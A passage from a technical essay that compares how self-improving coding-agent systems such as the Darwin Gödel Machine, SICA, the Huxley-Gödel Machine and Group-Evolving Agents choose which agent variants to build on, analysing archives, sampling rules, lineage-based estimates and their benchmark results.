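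*Hyperagents* replaces the midpoint of 0.5 with the mean of the three highest scores in the archive, so the steep part of the curve moves up as the agents improve. If the top three score 0.95, 0.93 and 0.91, the midpoint is 0.93, and the first factor is 1.8 times as large for an agent at 0.95 as for one at 0.85. ShinkaEvolve has a similar rule that uses the median score. But if most of the archive is weak, the median can be so far below the best agents' scores that those agents all end up on the flat part of the curve again.

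### Letting the system edit the rule

In most of the *Hyperagents* experiments, the agents cannot change the sampling rule, the evaluator or the task data. In a preliminary experiment in the appendix, the system starts by choosing parents uniformly at random, but the agents can rewrite this rule as they rewrite the rest of their code. The experiment compares sampling rules on two tasks, predicting whether a conference accepted a paper and designing reward functions for a simulated robot, with five runs per rule. The initial agent averages 0.030 on the test tasks.

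| Sampling rule | Average test score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random throughout | 0.428 | 0.407 to 0.432 |
| Editable, starting from random | 0.491 | 0.387 to 0.512 |
| Handcrafted, with the moving midpoint | 0.532 | 0.384 to 0.586 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The order is what one would hope for, but five runs are too few to establish it.

Random sampling achieves about four fifths of the handcrafted rule's gain. This is only weak evidence that the rule matters much less than having an archive at all, because part of the gain is easy to achieve. The initial agent scores zero on paper review because its answers are in the wrong format, so any rule that lets the system fix the format will show a large improvement.

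In every run, the agents replaced random sampling with some form of UCB within the first few iterations. Later versions added bonuses for diversity and for recent agents, and some increased exploration by 40% when the scores in the archive became too similar. The paper presents this as evidence that the system can rediscover classic search strategies. But the language model may only be reproducing them from its training data, since UCB is in many textbooks. Models do seem to default to particular choices. In *Automating Parent Selection Configuration in Genetic Programming with Agentic AI* (2026), some language models nearly always chose a tournament size of three when writing tournament selection code, while others nearly always chose seven.

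The experiment also gives the system little chance to learn which sampling rule works. At each step, the agent most recently added to the archive chooses the next parents, whether or not it scores well. An agent's score measures its performance on the two tasks, so the effects of a better sampling rule show up only later, in other agents' scores. *Hyperagents* says the editable rule failed to beat the handcrafted one because the rules the agents wrote were complex and sensitive, but this weak feedback could also be responsible.

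### Does a non-zero probability keep every path open?

Zhang and colleagues argue that because every agent keeps a non-zero probability of selection, any path to improvement remains feasible "given sufficient compute". This is nearly right if attempts are unlimited, but a non-zero probability isn't enough by itself. If an agent's chance of selection starts at 1/4 and halves with each attempt, it never reaches zero, but the agent still has a 58% chance of never being picked, even if the run lasts forever.

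The DGM's probabilities shrink more slowly. No weight is greater than 1, and each attempt adds at most one agent to the archive, so after t attempts an agent with weight w has a probability of at least w/(t + 1). Its weight doesn't fall until it has a working child. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, so the system is guaranteed to eventually pick every agent that hasn't reached a perfect score.

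For a path to be followed, each agent along it must be picked as a parent and still be able to edit code, and the language model must have some chance of proposing the right edit at each step. A path that breaks the editing tool in one step and repairs it in the next cannot be followed, because the agent with the broken tool cannot make the repair.

A run of 80 attempts is far from this limit. In the SWE-bench run, 51.3% of the children worked, which would have brought the archive to about 42 agents, including the original. Those agents had 41 working children between them, fewer than one each on average. Since some had several, many must have had none.

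If the weights in the archive add up to 3.2, an agent like C, with a score of 0.20 and no children, has about a 1.5% chance of being selected. If that stays the same for the last 40 attempts of a run, there is a 55% chance that the system never picks it in those attempts. If only one in ten edits to this agent would lead to something useful, the chance of finding such an edit in those 40 attempts is about 6%. The chance of completing a path that needs two such steps is about 0.2%.

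Raising the chance of finding even the single edit to 95% would take about 2,000 attempts, or $550,000 at $275 each, assuming the agent's share doesn't shrink as the archive grows. Go-Explore could rely on small probabilities because each attempt took so little computation. On a task with a simulated robot arm, its exploration phase used about 20 million frames, in bursts of at most 30 random actions.

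## Why a population can improve after its members have stopped

Using attempts on weak variants is worthwhile only if those variants sometimes lead to agents that the strong ones would not have produced. People who build archives usually make the more ambitious claim that a population can keep improving after every agent in it has stopped. To judge this claim, we need to know what has stopped.

### Three plateaus

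A plateau is a period in which further attempts or edits no longer raise the score by more than noise. A single instance, an agent that keeps editing itself, or a whole population can plateau.

An instance that keeps retrying the same task reaches a plateau. Suppose a coding agent has a 30% chance of fixing a bug each time it tries. Three tries give it a 66% chance of at least one success, and ten tries give it 97%. But if the bug is in a file too long for the agent's viewing tool to display, it will fail however often it tries. After many retries, most of the unsolved tasks are of this second kind, and only a change to the agent will help.

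An agent that edits itself can make such changes, so it can improve for longer. It reaches a plateau when none of the edits its language model is likely to propose would raise the score. The agent whose editing tool could only overwrite whole files reached a plateau at 40 tasks, because replacing the tool and rewriting the prompt each lowered the score.

Something similar happens to models that train on tasks and solutions they generate themselves. *Socratic-SWE* (2026) compared several such methods on the human-checked subset of SWE-bench that the DGM also used. Two of them, SPIRAL and Absolute-Zero, peaked after the second round of training and declined in the third. R-Zero gained 0.6 points in the first round, then fell to 0.8 points below the model it started from. The paper's own method was still improving in the third round, so a single lineage doesn't have to stall this early.

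A population reaches a plateau only when further edits to any of its stored variants no longer lead to a new best score. The best variant is one of those stored, so if the population is stuck, the best variant is stuck too. But the population can still improve when the best variant is stuck, because a weaker variant may be two edits away from overtaking it.

### The argument and its premises

The argument for populations has five premises:

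1. Some better agents are reachable only through worse ones, or are much easier to reach that way.
2. The archive keeps the worse ones.
3. The sampling rule returns to them often enough.
4. The editor can make the next step from there.
5. The test detects the gain.

If all five hold, the best score in the archive can rise even when no edit to the best agent would raise it. This doesn't imply that the score will rise soon, or that it can keep rising indefinitely.

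Any of the premises can fail. A system that resets its islands may have deleted the useful weak variant. In a large archive, the variant may be present but never become a parent. The language model may never generate the right edit. If the test has only 60 tasks, an improvement that solves one more is hard to distinguish from luck.

This argument differs from the general case for trying many things because of its premise about worse ancestors. If every better agent could be reached through a series of improvements, hill climbing would be enough, provided the scores were accurate, and keeping weak variants would mostly waste money.

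### More attempts compared with inheritance

Part of the benefit of evolving agents comes from choosing the best of many attempts, which doesn't require building on worse ancestors. Suppose a system makes N separate edits to the same starting agent, and the resulting agents' scores follow a normal distribution. On average, the best score is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for N = 10, 2.5 for N = 100 and 3.2 for N = 1,000. Each of these tenfold increases in N adds one standard deviation or less.

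If scores have a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of five points, the best of ten averages 27.7%, the best of 100 averages 32.5%, and the best of 1,000 averages 36.2%.

Inheritance shifts the mean score of new agents. If the best of ten children becomes the parent of the next ten, the new scores vary around that parent's score instead of the original agent's. If children inherit all of their parent's advantage and the spread stays the same, the expected best score after three rounds of ten attempts is 43.1%, higher than the expected best of 1,000 separate edits to the original.

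This is too optimistic, because the child with the highest score usually owes part of that score to luck. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, analysed the public logs of the DGM experiments and estimated that when one parent scored ten points higher than another, its children scored about 6.5 points higher on average. With that figure, each round raises the mean by 5 points instead of 7.7, and the expected best score after three rounds is 37.7%, so 30 attempts with inheritance still do slightly better than 1,000 without it.

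The spread will eventually change, because an agent that has fixed its obvious faults has less to gain from each edit. Inheritance also helps less if separate attempts can reach the best available answer. That may be why independent sampling did as well as ShinkaEvolve on several of the mathematical problems Gideoni and colleagues tried.

A system that always edits its best agent also benefits from building on earlier work, so inheritance isn't a reason to keep more than one possible parent.

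### When the first of two edits lowers the score

The example of the two editing tools gives such a reason. The original agent solves 40 tasks. With the new tool and the old prompt it solves 30, and with the new tool and a new prompt it solves 55. Suppose the tool always changes before the prompt, and each attempt has probability q of finding a particular edit that the system needs.

A greedy system never builds on the agent that scored 30, so it has to find both edits in one attempt. If finding one edit doesn't affect the chance of finding the other, each attempt succeeds with probability q², and the system needs 1/q² attempts on average.

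A system with an archive can find the edits one at a time. The first takes 1/q attempts on average. If the system then picks the weaker agent as the parent 20% of the time, each attempt has a probability of 0.2q of finding the second edit, so the second takes another 5/q attempts on average, for a total of 6/q.

| Chance of finding each edit (q) | With an archive (6/q) | Greedy (1/q²) |
|---|---|---|
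| 0.3 | 20 attempts | 11 attempts |
| 0.1 | 60 attempts | 100 attempts |
| 0.01 | 600 attempts | 10,000 attempts |

The two methods take equally long when q is 1/6. If the edits are easier to find than that, the greedy system is faster, because the archive system spends four fifths of its attempts elsewhere before it finds the second edit. The archive helps more when the path is longer. If q is 0.1, the agent needs three edits, and the score stays below 40 after each of the first two, the same assumptions give 110 attempts with an archive and 1,000 without one.

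A language model's edits aren't independent of each other, though. If it detects that the prompt describes the old tool, it will probably change both. At q = 0.01, the greedy system catches up if one attempt in 600 includes both edits. A better editor may therefore reduce the need for an archive, at least for traps this simple.

The calculation also assumes that the weaker agent's share of attempts stays at 20%, but a growing archive reduces that share. Suppose the weaker agent starts as one of five equally likely parents and each attempt adds another parent, so its share falls to a sixth, then a seventh, and so on. With q = 0.1, the system then needs more than 4,500 attempts for an even chance of finding the second edit, while the greedy system needs 69 for an even chance of finding both edits.

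The DGM's sampling rule is much more favourable to the weaker agent at first. If the archive held only the agents that scored 40% and 30%, the rule would pick the weaker one 47% of the time, because that agent has no children yet. Its share falls as stronger agents arrive, though more slowly because about half of the DGM's attempts add nothing to the archive. Keeping a stepping stone therefore doesn't help much unless the system returns to it fairly soon.

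### Mazes in which the goal misleads

The best-known evidence that pursuing a goal can prevent a system from reaching it comes from simulated robots in mazes. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) calls a problem deceptive if an algorithm that follows the score is unlikely to reach the solution. It compares such problems to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart, so you have to push them further in before you can get them out.

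In Lehman and Stanley's experiment, a small neural network steers a robot that has to reach a certain point within a time limit. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT modifies the networks, gradually adding nodes and connections. The researchers changed only how the algorithm scored the robots.

In the ordinary version, a robot scores higher the closer it finishes to the goal. In novelty search, it scores higher for finishing somewhere new, and the goal plays no part in the score. The novelty of a robot x is

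ρ(x) = (1/k) × the sum of the distances from x to its k nearest neighbours

Each distance here is between the places where two robots finish. The neighbours come from the current population and a record of earlier robots whose behaviour was unusual at the time. A third version assigned scores at random.

| Score based on | Medium maze: runs that solved it | Medium maze: average evaluations | Hard maze: runs that solved it |
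|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 |
| Chance | 21 of 40 | not reported | 4 of 40 |

The hard maze has dead ends that bring the robot close to the goal, so if robots are scored on closeness, one on the right route scores badly for a while. Rewarding closeness worked no better in this maze than assigning scores at random.

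Novelty search has limits too. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, novelty search solved it in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 of 100 for search guided by the ordinary score. Robots could now finish somewhere new by wandering into empty space, without learning anything about mazes. Its success also depends on how difference is measured. When two robots counted as different only if they finished at different distances from the goal, the success rate in the original hard maze fell to 11 of 40.

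These results support the premise that a search can reach a better solution by way of worse ones. They provide less evidence about archives of parents, because novelty search uses its record of past behaviour to judge what is new and takes parents from the current population. Limiting the record to 250 entries did no harm, and all 40 runs still solved the hard maze.

The DGM also doesn't search for novelty in this sense. Zhang and colleagues call the factor 1/(1 + n) a novelty bonus, but it depends only on how many working children an agent has, so two agents that behave identically get the same bonus if they have the same number. Lehman and Stanley designed their mazes to be deceptive, but it is an empirical question whether, and how often, the problem of improving a coding agent is deceptive too.

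### The Darwin Gödel Machine experiment

Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot, using models from 2024 and early 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) edited the agents' code in both experiments and attempted the SWE-bench tasks, while the cheaper o3-mini attempted the Polyglot tasks. The table shows the best score each version reached.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
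|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Greedy parents | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Fixed improver (the initial agent makes every edit) | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The Polyglot scores come from the 50 tasks used during the run. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the initial agent scored 14.2% and the best evolved agent 30.7%. Three runs of the full DGM averaged 40.7% on the 50 tasks, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the gain did not depend on one lucky run. Chance could have affected the SWE-bench comparison more.

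The best open-source agent that the SWE-bench team had checked by April 2025 scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks, using the same version of Claude, so the DGM had roughly matched a good human design. It led the field only briefly, if at all. According to *The End of Code Review* (2026), the best systems passed 50% on this benchmark by late 2024 and 70% by late 2025.

Many of the changes are ones a programmer might have made. The best SWE-bench agent can view part of a file and replace a particular piece of text. It also checks its patches and starts again if one is empty or changes only test files, making up to three attempts.

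In the best agent's lineage, the agents at iterations 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents, but each had a later descendant that outperformed all of its predecessors. Sakana AI reports that some weak ancestors were instrumental in finding features that led to large gains, and that simpler hill climbing might have discarded them.

The premise about worse ancestors predicts this pattern, but other explanations are possible. Some dips may be noise in the test. Even if an agent really is worse than its parent, the edit that made it worse may have contributed nothing to the later gain, and the later edits might have worked as well or better on the parent. Removing that edit from the final agent would help test this. A drop in the score would mean the edit had become useful, while a rise would mean it had been harmful all along.

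### Which comparison tests the archive?

On both benchmarks, the version without an archive finishes furthest behind the full DGM, but the gap greatly overstates how much the archive matters. This version always builds on its latest working agent, even if that agent is worse than the one before. If three successive agents score 20%, 26% and 18%, it next edits the one that scored 18%. The gap therefore reflects two differences, because the full DGM tends to choose good parents and also keeps weak ones available.

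An analysis by He shows that edits bring little improvement without selection by score. In the run without an archive, the average edit changed the score by 0.1 points. Simulations of that run suggest that if edits had gained more than about half a point on average, the best score would have been higher than the one observed.

The comparison also uses the same number of iterations for each system, but the costs differ. Zhang and colleagues estimate that their two main baselines, the fixed improver and the version without an archive, each cost about $10,000 on SWE-bench, less than half as much as the full DGM.

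*Hyperagents* includes a similar comparison with more repetition, running each version five times for 100 iterations. On the paper-acceptance task, the median test score was 0.710 with an archive and 0.0 without one. On the robot task, it was 0.372 with an archive and 0.116 without. Both differences are statistically significant. But the version without an archive again builds on whatever agent came last, so the experiment has the same weakness as the original.

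The greedy DGM is a much better baseline, because it always returns to the best agent so far when an edit fails. It gained 19.7 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full DGM, and 16 points on Polyglot, compared with 24. That is about two thirds of the full DGM's gain on both benchmarks. The remaining third appears to come from the freedom to build on agents other than the best, though some of it may be due to chance.

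*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* also shows how much greedy selection can achieve. Its system, SICA, stores every agent and its results, but only the best agent so far makes the next edit. The best agent is the one with the highest utility, which gives half the weight to benchmark performance and a quarter each to low cost and short running time.

Over 15 iterations, which cost about $7,000, SICA's score on 50 SWE-bench tasks rose from 17% to a high of 53%. The score was 38% at iteration 4, fell to 27% by iteration 8, rose to 47% at iteration 9, and was 27% again at iteration 13 before reaching 53% at iteration 14. SICA could return to a better earlier agent after each 27% score, while a system that always edits its latest agent would have had to continue from the one that had just scored 27%.

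The five-minute time limit on each task probably made the starting score lower than the model's ability would suggest. According to the paper, much of the early improvement came from faster file editing and lower costs. The paper also reports that the first ideas in a run strongly influenced the later ones, a problem that greedy selection doesn't solve. A run that began with a poor idea, such as caching open files, often went on to produce variations on it. A separate lineage might start from a better idea, which suggests another reason to maintain several, even if none of them has to pass through a dip.

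None of the DGM's baselines directly tests whether a population can improve after its best member has stopped improving. A direct test would start from a stalled greedy run and compare two ways of continuing it with the same additional budget. One would keep editing the best agent, and the other would sample parents from all the agents the run had produced. If only the second found a new best agent, and did so repeatedly, the result would be hard to explain without the archive.

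### Can selection work if the average edit doesn't help?

The DGM's logs suggest that even a mediocre editor can be good enough to make the next step. On SWE-bench, He found that a typical edit fixed about 7 of the 58 tasks on which both parent and child had been tested, and broke about 6 others. The average gain was 1.1 points, with a standard deviation of 7.2, part of which was noise.

The edits also didn't seem to help more with the failures that prompted them than with other failures. The DGM bases each edit on a task picked at random from those the parent agent failed, so one can check whether the child solves that task more often than the others the parent failed. Across 145 edits, the child solved the chosen task 12 times, and about 16 would be expected by chance. The diagnoses may still have been useful, because the DGM asks for general improvements, and an edit that helped equally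 with every failure would give the same result.

He then simulated the SWE-bench runs with edits that neither helped nor hurt on average, but whose effects varied as much as those of the real edits. The simulations used the DGM's rules for choosing parents and admitting children.

| Version | Best score observed | Median best score in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50% | 51% |
| Fixed improver | 39% | 44% |
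| No archive | 23% | 24% |

The simulations took their settings from the runs they imitated, so the close match is not an independent prediction. It does show that selection and inheritance are enough to produce a rise like the DGM's, even if the average edit brings no improvement. If some edits help by chance and their effects are heritable, a system can accumulate the helpful ones.

This strengthens the argument for populations because the editor doesn't have to be reliable, but it also weakens the argument because scores can rise without stepping stones. A weak agent in such a simulation has no hidden potential, since an edit is no more likely to help it than any other agent. If scores can rise this much anyway, the rise in the real run is poor evidence that the run depended on stepping stones.

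The simulations also suggest that the fixed improver scored lower partly because it produced fewer working agents for selection to choose from. In the SWE-bench logs, about 49% of attempts produced a working agent when agents edited themselves, compared with 33% when the initial agent made every edit.

### The ceiling set by a frozen model

A more basic objection is that rearranging prompts and tools doesn't change the foundation model. If the model can't understand a certain kind of bug, neither a different scaffold nor more agents in the archive will help. Zhang and colleagues concede that the DGM is "inherently limited by the capabilities of the underlying FM" (foundation model).

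The objection is that the editor may be unable to make the next step. The model that writes the edits may be unable to write the one the agent needs, or it may write a good tool that the model running the agent can't use well. In either case, the archive may still contain a promising variant, and the sampling rule may still select it again, but no available edit improves it.

SICA's edits to itself brought little improvement on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. The initial agent averaged 76% across the two tests, while o3-mini, one of the models it could call, scores 87% and 79% on them by itself. Often the main agent just passed the question to o3-mini. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* suggests that some of the added reasoning steps may even have interrupted the model's own reasoning and made the answers worse.

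The ceiling for SWE-bench is harder to identify. The DGM's best agent and the best checked open-source agent scored within a point of each other using the same Claude model. This is only weak evidence that both were near the model's limit, and a different scaffold might have scored higher. The evolved scaffold scored 59.5% when Zhang and colleagues ran it with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so at least some of the remaining failures were due to the old model.

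A population can keep improving after its members have stopped even if its model sets a ceiling, because the best agent may be stuck well below that ceiling. The ceiling still limits how long the improvement can continue, and with a fixed model and a fixed set of tasks, the population will presumably plateau too. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the DGM would have improved further in a longer run, and *Hyperagents* states that its experiments, which also used frozen models, do not establish unbounded improvement.

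Developers can raise the limit by switching to a better model, and a system could raise it by training its own model. Zhang and colleagues propose letting future agents rewrite the code that trains their model. SICA's developers see the limit partly as a safeguard, and expect self-improving systems to be riskier if they can change their weights as well as their scaffolds.

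## Lineages: judging an agent by its descendants

An archive is only useful if the system can identify which of its weaker agents are worth building on. The DGM evaluates an agent by its own score and its number of working children, but not by how well those children do. If two agents have the same score and five working children each, it treats them alike, even if one agent's children were all better than their parent and the other's were all worse.

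An agent's lineage is the chain of ancestors that leads to it. Its clade is the agent and all its descendants. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) takes the term "clade" from the biologist Julian Huxley. Mammals form a clade, and primates form a smaller clade within it. In an archive that grew from one agent, that agent's clade is the whole archive.

Biologists distinguish an organism's fitness, roughly how well it survives and reproduces, from its evolvability, the capacity to produce heritable variation that selection can use. Similarly, an agent's score differs from its metaproductivity, its capacity to give rise to better agents. An agent that fixes many bugs might have code so tangled that most edits break it, while one that fixes fewer might have a clean design that is easy to extend.

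Wang and colleagues define an agent's clade metaproductivity, or CMP, as the score one should expect from the best agent in its clade when the budget runs out:

CMP(a) = expected value of the highest true score in a's clade at the end of the run

This version assumes that the system can identify the best agent at the end. The clade includes a itself, so an agent that scores 60% and has only broken descendants still has a CMP of 60%. An agent that scores 40% but will probably lead to one that scores 75% has a higher CMP. The value also depends on the remaining budget and how the system will spend it. With one attempt left, the agent that scores 60% would probably be the better choice.

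### How the Huxley-Gödel Machine works

Nobody can observe CMP during a run, because it depends on agents that don't exist yet. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) estimates it from the descendants an agent already has:

estimated CMP = tests passed by everyone in the clade / tests taken by everyone in the clade

The DGM makes a child and then immediately tests it on a batch of tasks. HGM treats making agents and testing them as separate actions. At each step it does the following:

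1. **Decide whether to make an agent or run a test.** If N is the number of tests so far, HGM makes a new agent whenever N^0.6 is at least the number of agents in the archive. Otherwise it runs one more test. After 100 tests this allows about 16 agents, and after 800 tests about 55.

2. **If it makes an agent, choose a parent by clade.** HGM adds up the passes and failures in each agent's clade and draws a random number that reflects them. The agent with the highest number edits its own code, and the child enters the archive.

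3. **If it runs a test, choose an agent by its own results.** HGM draws random numbers in the same way, but ignores descendants. The agent with the highest number attempts one task, and the result also counts towards the estimates for all its ancestors.

This way of drawing numbers is called Thompson sampling, after a 1933 paper by William Thompson. Each number comes from a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible pass rates between 0 and 1:

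Beta(τ(1 + passes), τ(1 + failures))

The curve is wide when an agent or clade has taken few tests and narrow when it has taken many. A clade with an uncertain pass rate therefore sometimes draws a high number and gets another chance. The factor τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget. It starts at 1, reaches 2 when half the budget has been used, and keeps rising. As τ rises, all the curves narrow and the search shifts from exploration to exploitation.

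Separate testing lets HGM give up early on a bad agent. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that fails nine tasks in a row, which the older systems would keep testing. It also lets HGM spread its budget over more agents, since 800 tests would cover only 13 agents at 60 tests each.

When the budget runs out, HGM has to pick one agent to return. The one with the highest pass rate may have taken only a few tests, so HGM compares cautious estimates instead. For each agent, it finds a pass rate that the agent's true rate very probably exceeds, and it returns the agent for which this is highest. If the estimate is allowed a 5% chance of being too high, an agent that passed 9 of 10 tests gets 0.64 and one that passed 48 of 60 gets 0.70, so HGM returns the second. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reuses this rule and states it most clearly.

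This caution matters because HGM runs many tests in parallel and the easy ones tend to finish first. Wang and colleagues observed many agents that passed their first ten tests and then did much worse. This bias had almost disappeared once an agent had taken more than 50 tests.

### An example with two clades

Suppose X and Y each have two children, and all six agents have taken 20 tests.

| Agent | Passed by the agent | Passed by its children | Own score | Clade total | Estimated CMP |
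|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 12 of 20 | 2 and 4 of 20 | 0.60 | 18 of 60 | 0.30 |
| Y | 8 of 20 | 14 and 15 of 20 | 0.40 | 37 of 60 | 0.62 |

X solves more tasks than Y, but both of X's children are much worse than X, while both of Y's are much better than Y. HGM is therefore more likely to choose Y as a parent. If these were the only two candidates, Thompson sampling would almost never pick X, even at the start of a run when τ is 1.

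Y's children are candidates too. Neither has descendants yet, so each one's estimated CMP is its own score, 0.70 or 0.75. One of them will usually be the next parent, and HGM will pick Y less than one time in ten. A greedy rule would also choose the child that scores 0.75. The two methods differ more in how they treat the rest of the archive. HGM is far more likely to return to Y than to X, while a ranking by score would put X ahead of Y.

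The example also shows that HGM's estimate contains no information about an agent's potential until the agent has descendants. Before then, the estimate is based only on the agent's own test results, as in the systems HGM is meant to improve on.

### What the theorem proves

Wang and colleagues connect CMP to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only when it can prove that doing so is best. Their Theorem 1 states that anyone who could look up the true CMP of every agent could reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions, under these assumptions:

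- Only the score of the final agent counts, and nothing earned along the way.
- Tests are repeatable, so an agent's chance of passing a task doesn't depend on when it takes the test or what happened before.
- Searching for proofs uses none of the budget.
- Each self-modification uses exactly one unit of a known, finite budget.

The machine also knows the utility function. In this simplified setting, it repeatedly compares a parent with its new child, keeps one, and can never return to an agent it has given up. If it keeps the child, the final agent must come from the child's clade. The value of keeping either agent is therefore its CMP, the expected score of the final agent from its clade. Choosing the agent with the higher CMP is the best decision, and the Gödel machine would prove that it is.

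The proof is short because its assumptions remove most of what made the original problem hard. Schmidhuber's machine had only one life and had to account for the time it spent searching for proofs.

The theorem also concerns the true CMP, while HGM uses an estimate. The true CMP is an expectation about the best agent in a future clade, but the estimate is an average over all the agents in the present one. Wang and colleagues don't bound the difference between the two. HGM would resemble the Gödel machine in this setting if the estimate were accurate, which has to be tested by experiment.

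### Crowded clades and neglected ones

The estimate can go wrong when many weak descendants outweigh a strong one. Suppose clade P contains ten agents that have each taken 20 tests. Nine passed 6 each and one passed 16, so the estimate is 70/200, or 0.35. In clade Q, ten agents passed 8 of 20 tests each, which gives 0.40. Q ranks higher, although P contains an agent that appears to be twice as good as any in Q.

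HGM partly corrects for this by testing promising agents more. If the best agent in P passes 64 of another 80 tests, P's estimate rises to 134/280, or 0.48, and P overtakes Q. Wang and colleagues describe the result as a soft maximum, an average weighted towards the best agents. The strong agent is also a candidate itself, and weak relatives count against it only if they are its descendants. Averaging mostly makes HGM less likely to return to the strong agent's ancestors and branch off in a new direction.

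The opposite problem is a clade with too little data. An agent that would pass 40% of all tasks has about a one in three chance of passing at most one of its first five. If this happens to an agent with no children, it would draw a higher number than Y from the example about 4% of the time at the start of a run, and less than 1% once half the budget is gone. It is also unlikely to get more tests, because HGM allocates them by a similar draw. Thompson sampling gives clades with few tests a chance to be selected, but a smaller one if their early results were unlucky.

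Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, point to a related source of error in HGM, which gives agents different random tasks, so an agent can look good because its tasks were easy. Their system, SIFT, tests agents on the same 50 tasks. It also has a language model read a new agent's code and compare it with up to ten strong existing agents before the new agent takes the main tests or has any children.

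In one SIFT run, the model's comparisons favoured an agent with a lower test score than some others, and one of its children later got the highest score in the run. This is only one case, and when Fu and colleagues checked the model's judgements systematically, they compared them with the agents' own scores, not their descendants'. Reading the code might still help with new agents, for which HGM's estimate is no better than a score.

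### Does the estimate track later improvement?

Wang and colleagues tested the estimate on finished runs. For each agent, they found the highest score among its descendants, leaving out the agent itself. They then calculated how strongly this score correlated with the quantity each system uses to judge agents, which for the DGM and SICA is the agent's own score.

Including the best descendant's tests would have given HGM's estimate an unfair advantage, so the researchers removed the whole branch containing that descendant, along with the agent's own tests. They calculated each correlation twice, once giving more weight to agents whose estimates rested on more tests and once weighting all agents equally.

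| System | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| DGM | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| HGM | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

HGM's estimate has the highest correlation in every column, although its unweighted lead on SWE-bench is small. The correlations for the other two systems are also positive, so an agent's own score carries some information about its descendants.

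The analysis gives good evidence that metaproductivity is shared within a lineage, meaning that if some of an agent's branches do well, its best branch tends to do well too. It is weaker evidence that HGM can pick good parents during a run, because the estimates used all the tests from the finished run, many of which HGM hadn't yet carried out when it chose the parents. Removing the best branch also leaves nothing to measure for an agent with only one child, so the analysis can't cover the earliest decisions about an agent. Each system's figures appear to come from its own run, so the rows describe different sets of agents.

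### HGM's results

In the main comparison, each system started from the same agent and had a budget of 800 tests. The SWE-bench experiment used 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked subset, with GPT-5 editing the agents and GPT-5 mini attempting the tasks. The Polyglot experiment used two of Alibaba's Qwen models.

| System | SWE-bench score | SWE-bench CPU-hours | Polyglot score | Polyglot CPU-hours |
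|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 40.0% | | 20.3% | |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.67% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

SICA ran into repeated errors on SWE-bench after 360 tests, because its prompts had grown too long for the model.

HGM's lead over the DGM is small. On SWE-bench, HGM solved 34 of the 60 tasks (56.67%) and the DGM solved 32. Their Polyglot percentages match 18 and 16 tasks out of 59. HGM's 30.5% doesn't match any whole number of tasks out of the full 225, but Fu and colleagues treat it as a score on all 225 when they compare it with SIFT's 31.1%, so they may be comparing scores on different sets of tasks.

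The savings in computing time are much larger. HGM used 2.4 times fewer CPU-hours than the DGM on SWE-bench and 6.9 times fewer on Polyglot. Some of this probably comes from HGM's scheduling, which lets each processor start a new job as soon as it finishes the last, without waiting for a batch of tests to end. SIFT runs its jobs in a similar way, and Fu and colleagues found that this accounted for most of its speed-up. Isolating the effect of the clade estimate would require running HGM with the same schedule but choosing parents by their own scores.

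Wang and colleagues also ran HGM for 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, starting from a simpler agent with only a command-line tool. The score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. They then tested the resulting agent on the 207 of SWE-bench Lite's 300 tasks that don't appear in SWE-bench Verified. It scored 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for its original ancestor, so at least part of the improvement carried over to new tasks.

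The claim in the paper's title that HGM reaches "human-level" agent design rests on a comparison with SWE-agent, the best human-designed agent with officially checked results on SWE-bench Lite. When both agents ran on GPT-5 mini, HGM's agent solved one more of the 207 new tasks, so the two designs are about equally good on this test.

Choosing parents by clade doesn't prevent a plateau. Iacob and colleagues ran an HGM-based search on DeepSWE, another software engineering benchmark, using GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting. The best agent solved 75.0% of held-out tasks, compared with 68.8% for the model in a standard scaffold. The search found no better agent during the rest of the run. A second search, which also used feedback from a code reviewer that evolved alongside the agents, kept improving and reached 82.1%.

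### Group-Evolving Agents: sharing experience

HGM helps decide which lineage to continue, but each lineage still has to make its own discoveries. If one branch invents a good search tool and another invents a good way of checking patches, no agent gets both unless one branch reinvents what the other found. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, February 2026) describes a system, GEA, that addresses this by letting parents from different lineages share what they have learned.

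GEA picks two parents at a time. It ranks every agent in the archive by

score × √novelty

and takes the top two. To measure novelty, it compares which tasks each agent solved. If two agents each solved 30 tasks and 24 of these were the same, the distance between them is 1 − 24/30, or 0.2. An agent's novelty is its average distance to the four agents most similar to it. An agent that scores 40% with a novelty of 0.36 ranks slightly above one that scores 50% with a novelty of 0.2.

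GEA then collects from each parent the edits that produced its current code, its attempt at a task it failed, the full log of that attempt and the test result. Each parent receives the combined material from both and uses it to decide how to change its own code, so the two parents produce two children. As in the DGM, any working child joins the archive.

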